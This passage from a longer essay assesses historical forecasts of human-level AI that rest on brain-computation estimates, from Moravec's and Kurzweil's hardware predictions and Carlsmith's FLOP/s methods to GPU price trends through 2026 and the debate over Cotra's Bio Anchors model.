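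Moravec had the less demanding goal of replacing a piece of brain tissue with a program that does the same job. His figure of 10^14 instructions per second allows 1,000 for each neuron. He said this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second. He counted on efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of about a thousand neurons. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he reduced the size of the group to a few hundred and accepted that a finer-grained copy would need more computing, "maybe a lot".

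A forecast of human-level machines only requires that a machine behave as capably as a person, by whatever means, and the brain sets no lower limit on how much computing that takes. Carlsmith's own summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compares the problem to building a bridge. Counting the bricks in an old bridge shows how many are enough, but not the fewest that would work. If the old bridge is made of steel, it makes little sense to ask how many bricks it is "equivalent" to.

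This distinction helps Moravec and Brain. Their argument needs only a sufficient amount of computing, so an estimate that is too high makes their predicted date later without refuting the forecast. But that much computing is sufficient only with the right program.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for any cognitive task a brain can do. His preferred approach, the mechanistic method, models the signals that pass between neurons. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each pulse at a synapse, so 10^13 to 10^15 pulses per second would require 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Calculating when neurons fire takes 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 100 billion neurons, which gives the same range. He thought learning would fit within that range too, but he was less sure.

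| Method | Starting point | Estimate (FLOP/s, except where stated) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional, with Moravec's retina figure | Detecting edges and movement | 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second |
| Functional, with retina networks | Predicting the pulses a retina sends | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional, with the visual cortex | Recognising objects in pictures | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
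| Limit | The brain's power supply and the laws of physics | At most about 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | How fast the brain moves information | 10^14 or less by one comparison, 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 by another |

The functional method extends Moravec's method to the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. An image-recognition network of the time could classify ten pictures a second with about 10^10 FLOP/s. To estimate a figure for the brain from this, Carlsmith had to assume how much of the visual cortex does the same job and how much more computing the network would need to match a person fully. He called his numbers for both "very made-up".

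The limit method starts from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Under this principle, an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. The brain could exceed that figure if it works in ways that erase few bits. Carlsmith found it more persuasive that the brain seems to use far more energy than the physical minimum. A single pulse in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit.

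Carlsmith did not vet the communication estimates, which use the brain's capacity to move information as a clue to its capacity to compute. They differ by a factor of at least a hundred, depending on whether the brain is compared with a single graphics chip or with supercomputers.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s, which is also Marshall Brain's figure, is more likely than not to be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that the task requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. He is not a neuroscientist, and he acknowledged that his way of finding experts may have favoured those sympathetic to low figures. His report is still the best starting point, because it shows the assumptions behind each number and gives a probability where earlier writers gave a single figure.

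### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has mostly reused these figures. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from the same number and raises it by a factor of 10 to 100, on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. Its central figure for the hardest tasks is 10^24 FLOP per year, or about 3 × 10^16 per second, uncertain by a factor of 100 either way. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, from a range of 10^15 to 10^17, as a unit of measurement. It does not claim that this much computing would reproduce a mind, and says the question has "no canonical answer".

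These estimates agree fairly well, but they draw on the same few older reviews, so their agreement adds little evidence. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) separately derives the highest recent estimate, 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per firing and by 1,000 to 2,000 firings per second, the fastest rate physically possible for the cells. At Carlsmith's upper figure for the average rate, one firing per second, the same calculation would give about 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s. The paper's estimate therefore differs from Carlsmith's mainly because it is based on the brain's peak activity rather than its usual activity. A second method in the same paper, which divides the brain's supposed storage capacity by a response time, gives 6.24 × 10^18.

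### Complex neurons, chemical signals and memory

Critics of the lower estimates argue that a single neuron does far more than add up its inputs. Its branches process signals before they reach the cell body. When David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a neural network in 2020 to imitate a detailed model of one neuron from the cortex, the network needed about 10^10 FLOP/s. For 100 billion neurons, that rate comes to 10^21 FLOP/s, a million times Carlsmith's preferred figure.

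But much of this detail may not matter to what the brain accomplishes. Carlsmith applied the same reasoning to a graphics chip, the V100, as if he did not know how it worked. If each of its 20 billion transistors counted as one FLOP per clock cycle, the chip would perform 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. It delivers only about 10^14, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Brains may contain similar redundancy, since recordings suggest that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons often follows only about ten underlying variables. The analogy shows only that brain estimates could be too high, and they could also be too low if the model leaves out a part that matters.

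Besides sending pulses, neurons release chemicals that drift through the surrounding tissue and change how whole groups of cells respond. Other brain cells, called glia, also influence neurons. Carlsmith accepted that these signals matter but doubted that they would add much to the estimate, because most act slowly or affect many cells at once. For example, a neuron may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet of certain signalling chemicals. Glia are about as numerous as neurons and use much less energy, so even a generous allowance for them might only double the total. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told Carlsmith that estimates are probably already wrong by so many orders of magnitude that a factor of two makes little difference.

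Timing is harder to dismiss. Carlsmith's range counts computation at a synapse only when a pulse arrives. If something important happens there every millisecond, whether or not a pulse arrives, even one FLOP per step raises the total to 10^17 or 10^18 FLOP per second. Learning could involve such processes, and neuroscientists can't yet observe enough of what happens inside a synapse to rule them out.

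Researchers are far from settling these questions even for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. They have had a map of the connections between those neurons since 1986. Models now reproduce some of the worm's behaviours, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, but in 2020 no simulated worm yet behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Computing power can't be the obstacle with so few neurons. Researchers don't know enough about what the cells do, and without that knowledge they can't say which details a larger model could safely omit.

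Another objection is that operations per second are the wrong measure. A processor does no work while it waits for data, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory capacity and the speed of links between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than raw processing does. The V100 delivers a tenth of Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s but has only about 30 gigabytes of memory. Storing the brain's synapses at five bits each would take roughly 60,000 to 600,000 gigabytes, or 2,000 to 20,000 times as much.

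Moravec and Brain both allowed for memory, and Moravec's 100 million megabytes fall within that range. A program that matches human behaviour by other means might not need to store the equivalent of a brain's synapses, so the objection is strongest against plans to copy the brain closely. Still, computers could match the brain in operations per second well before any machine can run such a copy.

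### What the uncertainty means in years

The spread in brain estimates can be converted into years by counting the doublings between the lowest and highest estimates and multiplying by the time each doubling takes. Carlsmith's mechanistic range runs from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second, a factor of 10,000, or about 13.3 doublings. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every two years, those doublings take about 27 years.

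| Range of brain estimates | Doublings | Years, if doubling takes 1 year | Years, if 18 months | Years, if 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's successive figures, 10^12 to 10^14 | 6.6 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| Carlsmith's mechanistic range, 10^13 to 10^17 | 13.3 | 13 | 20 | 27 |
| Carlsmith's "probably enough" to his "unlikely to need more", 10^15 to 10^21 | 19.9 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Levels in the emulation roadmap, 10^15 to 10^30 | 49.8 | 50 | 75 | 100 |

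Because the forecasts assume exponential growth in computing power, even a large error in the brain estimate causes a fairly short delay. If Moravec's estimate was a hundred times too low, hardware parity would come about 13 years later, assuming computing power doubles every two years. But he and Brain also wanted to name a decade. To date parity to within five years either way at that rate, the brain estimate has to be accurate to within a factor of about six, and Moravec's own scaling from retina to brain is uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

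The conversion also assumes that computers keep improving at the same pace. If doublings take longer, every factor of ten in the brain estimate adds more years to the forecast, and the dates based on high estimates are delayed the most.

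## When affordable computers reached the predicted power

Most of the hardware forecasts name a speed, a price and a date, so anyone can check them against the computers later sold, whatever speed a brain needs. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 10^13 operations per second. He forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998) and again in 2004, he recalled the personal computer's price as $10,000. His 1998 forecast was 10^14 operations per second for $1,000. Compared with the price printed in *Mind Children*, that required ten times as much computing per dollar, not the hundred times his recollection implies.

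Kurzweil made a bolder forecast in *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008). He predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach his estimate of the brain's power, 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, by around 2020, and that the average personal computer would equal 1,000 brains by 2029.

The table treats each price as being in dollars at the time of the forecast and adds a rounded equivalent in 2025 dollars, based on US consumer prices.

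| Forecast | Operations per second | Price | In 2025 dollars | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million | $27 million | Before 2010 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $1,000 | $2,700 | 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | $2,000 | Before 2030 |
| Brain, 2003 | 10^13 | $500 | $900 | 2020 |
| Brain, 2003 | 10^15 | $1,000 | $1,750 | 2040 |
| Kurzweil, 2008 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 | $1,500 | About 2020 |

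The supercomputer forecast came true about six years early. In 2004, Moravec reported that Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 dual-processor Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured the system's speed at over 10 trillion operations per second.

### Brain's games machine and the PlayStation 5

Brain described his 2020 computer as a $500 machine on which "every kid" would play video games, which is enough detail to compare it with a real product. Sony's PlayStation 5 went on sale on 12 November 2020, and Sony Interactive Entertainment's *PlayStation 5 Launches this November at $399 for PS5 Digital Edition* (2020) gives its specification.

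| | Brain's forecast | PlayStation 5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10 trillion operations per second | 10.3 trillion FLOP/s at peak | 3% faster |
| Price | $500 | $499.99, or $399.99 without a disc drive | None |
| Working memory | 1 terabyte | 16 gigabytes | About 60 times too little |
| Storage | 1 to 2 petabytes | 825 gigabytes | 1,200 to 2,400 times too little |

The console matches the forecast speed only if you count its graphics chip. The console's general-purpose processor has eight cores, each running at up to 3.5 billion clock ticks per second. Even at a generous four instructions per tick, that makes about 10^11 instructions per second, a hundredth of the forecast. Brain probably meant floating-point operations, because he compared his machine with NEC's Earth Simulator, and engineers rate supercomputers by their floating-point speed. But they normally measure that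 speed on 64-bit numbers (stored as 64 binary digits), which games chips handle much more slowly than the 32-bit numbers behind Sony's figure.

Brain got memory wrong because he picked a high growth rate, assuming that computers improve by a factor of 1,000 or 10,000 every 20 years. By his own account, the memory of a home computer had grown from 64 kilobytes in 1982 to 128 megabytes in 2002, a factor of 2,000. The same growth over the next 20 years would have given 256 gigabytes, but reaching a terabyte required a factor of nearly 8,000. The PlayStation 5 has 125 times the memory of that 2002 computer. It is a slightly unfair comparison for storage, because Sony gave it a small, fast solid-state drive. Still, the hard disks that Brain described in 2015 held 6 terabytes, less than a hundredth of a petabyte.

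In the 2015 book, Brain repeated the extrapolation with a factor of 1,000 and got 128 gigabytes of memory and 250 terabytes of storage for 2020. Those figures were closer, though memory was still 8 times too high and storage 300 times too high, and his speed forecast was now ten times too low. No single growth rate fits all three quantities, so his success with speed in 2003 was partly luck.

The ratio Moravec relied on, one megabyte of memory per MIPS, also failed to hold. At that ratio, a machine as fast as the PlayStation 5 would have about 10 terabytes of memory. He allowed for exceptions such as video processors, which have far more speed than memory, and the console's graphics chip is one such processor.

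### From faster clocks to more cores

Brain's list of Intel processors shows that growth in speed stopped coming from faster clocks. Clock speed rose from 4.7 million ticks per second in 1981 to 1.5 billion in 2000, more than 300-fold, but had reached only 4 billion by 2015, because faster clocks made chips too hot. Manufacturers kept adding transistors and used many of them for extra cores, which work in parallel.

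Graphics chips took this much further, because a computer can work out the colour of each point in a picture separately. NVIDIA's Titan X graphics card of 2016 had 3,584 small cores, and its RTX 5090 of 2025 has 21,760. The newer card is nearly ten times as fast, with six times as many cores and a clock about 50% faster. Its clock is still much slower than that of Intel's 2015 processor.

Thousands of cores speed up only work that can be divided into many independent pieces. Moravec's retina calculation, with its million separate detections per image, divides very well, as does the arithmetic in neural networks. A program in which every step needs the previous step's result gains almost nothing from the extra cores.

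Graphics chips reached the forecast speeds with conventional transistors, though neither Moravec nor Kurzweil expected growth to continue this way. Moravec thought components that use the wave behaviour of electrons would gradually replace conventional transistors. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end around 2019 and new designs, such as chips with thousands of layers, to continue the growth after that.

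### When consumer hardware passed each mark

A single consumer chip passed 10^13 operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic with Nvidia's Titan X, which performed 11 trillion and cost $1,200. bit-tech's *Nvidia outs new Pascal Titan X* (2016) reported that Nvidia's chief hardware engineer had bet its chief executive that one chip could exceed 10 trillion. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces “NVIDIA Titan X” Video Card* (2016) gave the card's sale date as 2 August 2016. Its price was about $1,600 in 2025 dollars, which left $1,100 of Moravec's $2,700 for the rest of the computer. His 1988 forecast for personal computers came true around 2016, some 14 years early. In 2020, the PlayStation 5 met the forecast as a complete machine for about $620 in 2025 dollars.

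The next tenfold increase came with the RTX 5090, released on 30 January 2025 at $1,999, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*. NVIDIA rates it at 104.8 trillion FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, against 82.6 trillion for the RTX 4090 of 2022. Moravec's 1998 price is worth about $2,000 in 2025 dollars, so the card alone cost as much as he had allowed for the whole computer. On a strict reading, a computer with the predicted power was not quite available at his price, with five years left in his forecast.

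No consumer card has reached 10^15 operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic. But AI programs mostly use shorter numbers, because neural networks tolerate rough arithmetic and a chip can process more short numbers at once. The Titan X could already perform 44 trillion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers, four times its 32-bit rate, according to PCWorld's *Nvidia monstrous new Titan X graphics card stomps onto scene*. The table below gives the year by which a consumer product had passed each mark at its peak rate, with launch prices in 2025 dollars.

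| What counts as an operation | 10^13 | 10^14 | 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction on a general-purpose processor | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 2016 (Titan X, $1,600) | 2025 (RTX 5090, $2,000) | Not yet |
| 16-bit arithmetic | By 2016 | By 2020 (RTX 3080, $870) | Not yet |
| 8-bit arithmetic | By 2016 | By 2020 (RTX 3080, $870) | 2022 (RTX 4090, $1,750), if skipped zeros count |
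| 4-bit arithmetic | By 2016 | By 2020 | 2025 (RTX 5090, $2,000) |

The RTX 4090 has a feature called sparsity, which lets it skip zeros when they make up half the numbers in a network and are arranged in a suitable pattern. NVIDIA counts the skipped operations as done, which doubles the advertised rate. Without them, the chip performs 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is less than 10^15.

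### Which operations Moravec meant

The ten-digit numbers in Moravec's example of an instruction take 34 bits each, so the RTX 5090's 32-bit rate is the closest match to his unit. NVIDIA puts that rate at 104.8 trillion operations per second, but it counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations even when a core does both in one step. The card's 21,760 cores run at 2.407 billion cycles per second, so they can execute about 52 trillion instructions per second, or roughly half of Moravec's 10^14.

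He would probably have accepted a graphics chip's rating for the work it does well, because he rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess and only 1,000 MIPS for anything else. Rated the same way, an RTX 5090 would get about 50 million MIPS for images and neural networks, and far less for tasks that can't be split into parts that run at the same time.

The 4-bit figures are harder to accept as matching his estimate, because a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. They also exaggerate how much new products improve on old ones. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* traced much of the RTX 5090's advertised gain to the new format and found it only 27% faster than its predecessor when both used 8-bit numbers. But short numbers may be a fair measure for brain estimates that count pulses at synapses, because synapses aren't precise either. A forecaster who wants to use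 them should say so before the forecast date, because the choice between 4 and 32 bits changes the RTX 5090's speed by a factor of 16.

All these figures are also peaks, which real programs seldom reach. The RTX 5090's memory can deliver 1,792 gigabytes per second, or 448 billion 32-bit numbers. To run at full speed, the chip must use each one more than 200 times. Some AI calculations reuse numbers that much, but many programs don't. If a program sustains a third of the peak, parity comes about 1.6 doublings later, or three to four years at recent rates of growth.

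### Computing per dollar

Those rates are well below the yearly doubling that Moravec saw in the late 1990s and Kurzweil assumed would last. *Trends in GPU price-performance*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that graphics chips' performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, a 17-fold gain per decade. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber (2006) called it a "trivial" prediction that computers would keep getting about 1,000 times faster every decade. He expected many computers to have substantially more raw power than a brain by around 2020. He named no price, so that forecast is hard to score, but computers did not get 1,000 times faster per decade at constant cost.

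More recently, Epoch AI estimated that the performance per dollar of the chips data centres bought rose by about 49% a year, after inflation, from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. That is a doubling every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation.

The two trends aren't strictly comparable. The newer one multiplies each chip's operations by their bit length, so that switching to shorter numbers alone doesn't count as progress. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) instead charts peak 32-bit speed. It counts the purchase price but not electricity or cooling, which matter a good deal for a card like the RTX 5090 that draws 575 watts.

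Home buyers have done worse than data centres. Between the Titan X and the RTX 5090, 32-bit speed per dollar at launch prices rose about 7.5-fold after inflation, doubling every 2.9 years. Then a shortage of memory chips drove prices up. The RTX 5090 averaged $9,400 in the United States in October 2026, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* (2026), and TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reported that prices across graphics cards had risen 35% in three months. In late November, TechRadar's *Black Friday 2026 graphics card deals* (2026) listed an RTX 5090 at $6,499.99 and the slower RTX 5080 at $2,249.99. German prices for both had begun to fall by 30 November, according to Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026), but were still far above launch levels.

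At those prices, the RTX 5080 delivers about a quarter less 16-bit arithmetic per inflation-adjusted dollar than the RTX 3080 did at its 2020 list price of $699. Affordable computers no longer meet Moravec's 1998 target either. Hardware that performs 10^14 32-bit operations per second cost about $2,000 at the start of 2025 and three times as much at the end of 2026. None of the forecasters allowed for computers reaching parity at a stated price and then becoming more expensive. Moravec's forecast extends to 2030 and will look right again if the shortage ends.

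Brain's forecast for 2040 is less secure than it looked in early 2025. At the November 2026 price of an RTX 5080, 32-bit computing per dollar would have to increase about 22-fold, or four and a half doublings, for $1,000 to buy 10^15 operations per second. That would take until about 2034 at the data-centre rate of improvement and until about 2040 at the slower consumer rate.

Kurzweil's forecast failed however the calculations are counted. In 2020, $1,000 bought two PlayStation 5s, which together delivered a thousandth of the 2 × 10^16 calculations per second he had predicted. The RTX 5090, launched five years later at twice the price, reached only a sixth of that number, even with 4-bit calculations and skipped zeros counted. His forecast that the average computer of 2029 will match 1,000 brains requires 1,000 times as much computing power as his 2020 forecast.

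### What the hardware forecasts can support

Moravec deserves credit for his 1988 forecast. In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that chip progress was about to end, and similar warnings appeared in 1996. Moravec expected progress to continue despite such warnings, and his forecast was too cautious, at least for work that graphics chips do well.

The falling price of computing is not evidence of how much computing power it takes to match a brain. The price would have fallen just as fast whether that figure was 10^12 or 10^17 operations per second. When the Titan X passed 10^13 operations per second, it confirmed Moravec's forecast about the computer market but left his brain estimate as uncertain as before.

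Now that affordable computers have reached the predicted power, the rest of the argument is easier to test. Through the 1980s, Moravec could blame the failures of robots on computers that were a million times too slow. By his 1988 estimate, affordable computers have been powerful enough for about ten years, so anyone who still accepts that estimate has to blame software for whatever machines can't yet do. Raising the estimate instead would postpone the test. Kurzweil accepted that processing power was "necessary but not sufficient" and called software the more important part.

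The $1,000 price has also mattered less than Moravec expected, because AI companies run their programs on expensive machines shared among many users. NVIDIA's H100, one of the data-centre chips they use, cost about $26,000 in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. A program could therefore reach human level at office work years before or after a home computer matches the brain's computing power. Cheap hardware matters more for a robot that has to carry its own computer.

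## Whether intelligence follows once the hardware is there

Computers improved enormously between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs improved only slowly, which seems to contradict the third premise, that software soon follows hardware. Moravec's explanation was that hardly any of the new computing power had reached the people writing AI programs.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

In his 1998 paper, Moravec estimated that general computing power grew 100,000-fold over those three decades, while a typical AI program still had about 1 MIPS to run on. In the late 1950s, the few AI centres had some of the largest computers of the day, such as the IBM 704, which ran at a good fraction of a MIPS. Then money became tighter and research groups multiplied, so laboratories used advances in electronics to buy cheaper computers instead of faster ones. Researchers who had once shared a machine eventually had one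 each. The PDP-10 of the 1970s ran at just under 1 MIPS. A VAX, common in the early 1980s, cost $100,000 and ran at 1 MIPS, as did a $10,000 Sun workstation a few years later and a $1,000 personal computer in 1990.

Once 1 MIPS had become that cheap, nobody had a reason to buy less, and falling prices finally led to faster computers. AI programs typically had 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Moravec linked this growth to new abilities. A vision program with 1 MIPS could follow a white line, and one with 100 MIPS could follow a road, as Carnegie Mellon's self-driving Navlab vehicles did on long trips. Programs that could read most printed text appeared when common computers reached 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces appeared at 100. In 1992, a Carnegie Mellon group demonstrated Sphinx II, which transcribed continuous speech with a vocabulary of several thousand words.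 It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuitry. Four years later, a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The proof took five weeks at 50 MIPS and would have taken nearly five years at 1 MIPS.

Moravec used chess as a comparison case because computer companies lent chess programmers their fastest machines during decades when most AI researchers had no access to them. Chess programs improved steadily, from beginner level in 1956 to world champion level in 1997. Moravec attributed this to a few good ideas, large stores of openings and endgames, and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine.

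The plateau is a good defence of the premise, because if programs had 1 MIPS throughout, their failures are poor evidence of what they could have done with more. The successes of the 1990s are harder to interpret, because the methods changed along with the machines. Programmers wrote the letter detectors in early text readers by hand, while later programs learned from examples, and Sphinx II learned from hundreds of hours of recorded speech. Moravec thought faster computers had made such learning practical. He was probably right, but someone still had to invent the learning methods and collect the recordings. Chess comes closest to separating the effect of faster machines from that of new methods, but it has fixed rules, which most tasks lack.

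### McCarthy's comments on the 1976 draft

John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence and ran the Stanford laboratory where Moravec worked, had doubted the argument from the start. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, which McCarthy wrote in response to Moravec's draft, is dated 29 May 1976, 17 days after the date on the draft.

McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence, or even human-level vision, with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times what Moravec thought necessary. He also thought that existing computers could achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed them well enough. Moravec had stated that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, which McCarthy called "simply false".

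McCarthy then used Moravec's own figures to argue against him. By those figures, analyzing an image took 1,000 simple operations, each of which took 160 seconds on a PDP-10. A complete analysis of one picture would therefore take 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. McCarthy estimated that the KL-10, a faster model, would take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. He argued that if a brute-force solution to vision existed, Moravec could demonstrate it on one photograph by leaving the computer on overnight.

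This argument is strong because extra time can make up for a slow computer but not for a missing method. Moravec's best reply came from his own work with the camera-guided vehicle. When each picture takes nine hours, a researcher can test only one idea a night and cannot use methods that learn from millions of pictures. McCarthy partly conceded this when he added that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the million-fold increase. The two men therefore disagreed mainly about whether anything besides faster computers was needed.

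McCarthy was right that the methods of 1976 were inadequate. He also claimed that the computers of 1976 were adequate, but fifty years later there is no evidence for this, since nobody has written a program with human-level intelligence that runs on them, or come close. He warned against favouring neural nets just because animals have them, since evolution cannot reach every possible design. The reasoning is sound, but the programs that eventually made the best use of large computers were neural networks.

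### Running a program and training it

Moravec's and Brain's dates depend on running compute, the operations per second that a finished system needs. A neural network also has to acquire its abilities through training. A computer runs it on a vast number of examples and, after each batch, adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training compute is the total number of operations in this process, so it is measured in FLOP rather than FLOP per second.

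The difference is large. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. The Virginia Tech supercomputer, which reached Moravec's 1988 brain estimate of 10^13 operations per second by 2004, would have needed more than 300 years to train it. A single RTX 5090 running at its peak 32-bit speed would need about 30 years, if its memory could hold the model.

A computer that can run an intelligent program may be far too slow to produce one, so some of the delay after hardware parity came from a shortage of hardware rather than ideas. This supports Moravec's general view that computing power held AI back, but it weakens his method of predicting when human-level AI will arrive, which compares the brain only with the machine that runs the program.

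Moravec himself distinguished between the computing needed to train a robot's programs and the computing needed to run them. In the 1998 paper he expected factories to train the programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those the robots carried, then copy the results into every robot. Companies now do much the same, training a model once and running many copies. A computer 1,000 times as fast as his figure for the brain would perform 10^17 operations per second and could train GPT-3 in about twelve days. But Moravec did not estimate how much training a humanlike mind would take, and his date for the hardware allowed no time for it.

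### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built that allowance into a forecast in 2020. Her report, "Bio Anchors", estimates when someone will be able to afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, explained the method in *Biological Anchors* (2022) and thought such a system would probably have to be about as smart as a human. The calculation has six steps.

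1. Estimate the brain's running compute, and from it the size of a neural network that could do as much. Cotra relied on Carlsmith's work, with its central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, and allowed for machine learning being less efficient than a brain.
2. Estimate the compute needed to train a network of that size with the methods of 2020.
3. Lower that requirement each year for algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same result with less computing. Cotra assumed that the requirement would halve every two to three years.
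4. Project how fast the price of computing will fall.
5. Project how much someone will be willing to spend on one training run.
6. Find the year in which the affordable amount overtakes the required amount. Since every input is uncertain, the result is a spread of probabilities over many years.

The second step contributes most of the uncertainty about the requirement. A network that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and learns from 10^13 examples would need 10^28 FLOP to train if it worked on each example for one second, or 100,000 times as much as GPT-3. If it had to act for an hour before it could tell whether it did well, it would need about 4 × 10^31 FLOP, and if it had to act for a year, about 3 × 10^35. Nobody knew which of these periods, called horizons, mattered for skills such as long-term planning, so Cotra calculated results for several.

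Cotra also used quite different starting points. One was the computing a human brain does while growing up, about 10^24 FLOP at 10^15 FLOP/s for 30 years. Another was all the computing done by animal nervous systems during evolution, nearly all of it in nematode worms. She gave each of these "anchors" a weight and combined them, which produced a median date of about 2052.

### Yudkowsky's objection

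Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the method would fail whatever anchors forecasters chose. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an invented dialogue in which he debates Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He held that the date of AGI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge. In his view, forecasters can graph the first but not the second, they know almost nothing about the third, and an error in either of the last two is enough to make the predicted date badly wrong.

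Yudkowsky's main argument is an analogy with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. That prediction looks absurd because people know how differently brains and chips use electricity. Yudkowsky argued that brains and machines use computation just as differently, and that comparing their operations per second seems reasonable only because nobody understands either use of computation well enough to see the difference.

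Yudkowsky gave one example of such a difference. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain must complete a moment of perception in about 100 successive steps, with huge numbers of cells working in parallel. A chip can perform billions of steps in succession. A fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one by doing the tasks in turn, but a slow parallel machine cannot always imitate a serial one. He was therefore confident that a skilled enough designer could match a human mind with fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. He did not claim that the first AGI would be this efficient, since it might need more or less computing than a brain.

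The energy analogy goes too far in one respect. More calculation often makes a program better, as the chess programs showed, while more electricity helps only if it is used for more calculation. This gives forecasters a reason to follow computing power rather than electricity, but no reason to expect anything special when computing power reaches the brain's level, which was Yudkowsky's point.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that Bio Anchors was better for bounding the date than for pinpointing it. The model estimates the computing power needed for one demanding route to transformative AI, and if researchers find a route that needs less, the date will be earlier. On this reading, much of Yudkowsky's criticism is a reason to expect AGI sooner than the model's date, but it does not make the model useless. However, Cotra published probabilities for a range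 of years, with substantial weight both before and after the median, so readers naturally took them as a forecast rather than a limit.

The researcher Carl Shulman defended the attention to computing. He pointed out that over the history of AI, the available computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while the human labour had grown by only a few. More computing also helps people find better algorithms, because they can run more experiments and try methods that smaller machines could not handle. So the growth of knowledge, which Yudkowsky said no one could graph, partly follows the growth of computing. Shulman's argument doesn't require an estimate of the brain's computing power, and it would support a forecast that extrapolated from the performance of existing AI systems.

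Yudkowsky also disputed Cotra's assumption about the rate of algorithmic progress. If the computing needed for a task halves every two to three years, researchers in 2006 could have matched any AI system of 2021 by using about fifty times as much computing. He did not believe this, because researchers in 2006 were only just learning to train networks with more than a few layers. Of Cotra's assumptions, this one turned out to be the most clearly wrong.

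### How Cotra's inputs turned out

By February 2026, most people in the field expected AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, according to Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra had moved her median forecast to 2040 in 2022. Alexander examined which of her inputs caused the difference.

Alexander compared rates of growth in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the methods. Epoch AI gives better filtering of training data as an example of an innovation that raises efficiency. If such an innovation lets a developer reach the same ability with a third of the computing, each operation achieves as much as three did before. By Alexander's figures, effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, including a factor of 3 from better algorithms. Cotra had expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, as had Tom Davidson, who published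 an extended version of her model in 2023.

Both came close on spending and on the price of computing, which is impressive given how much companies have since spent on data centres. They did not account for training runs getting longer. Their large error was to put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, when it was about 200%. Over ten years, the expected rate would make computing 14 times as effective, while the actual rate would make it 59,000 times as effective.

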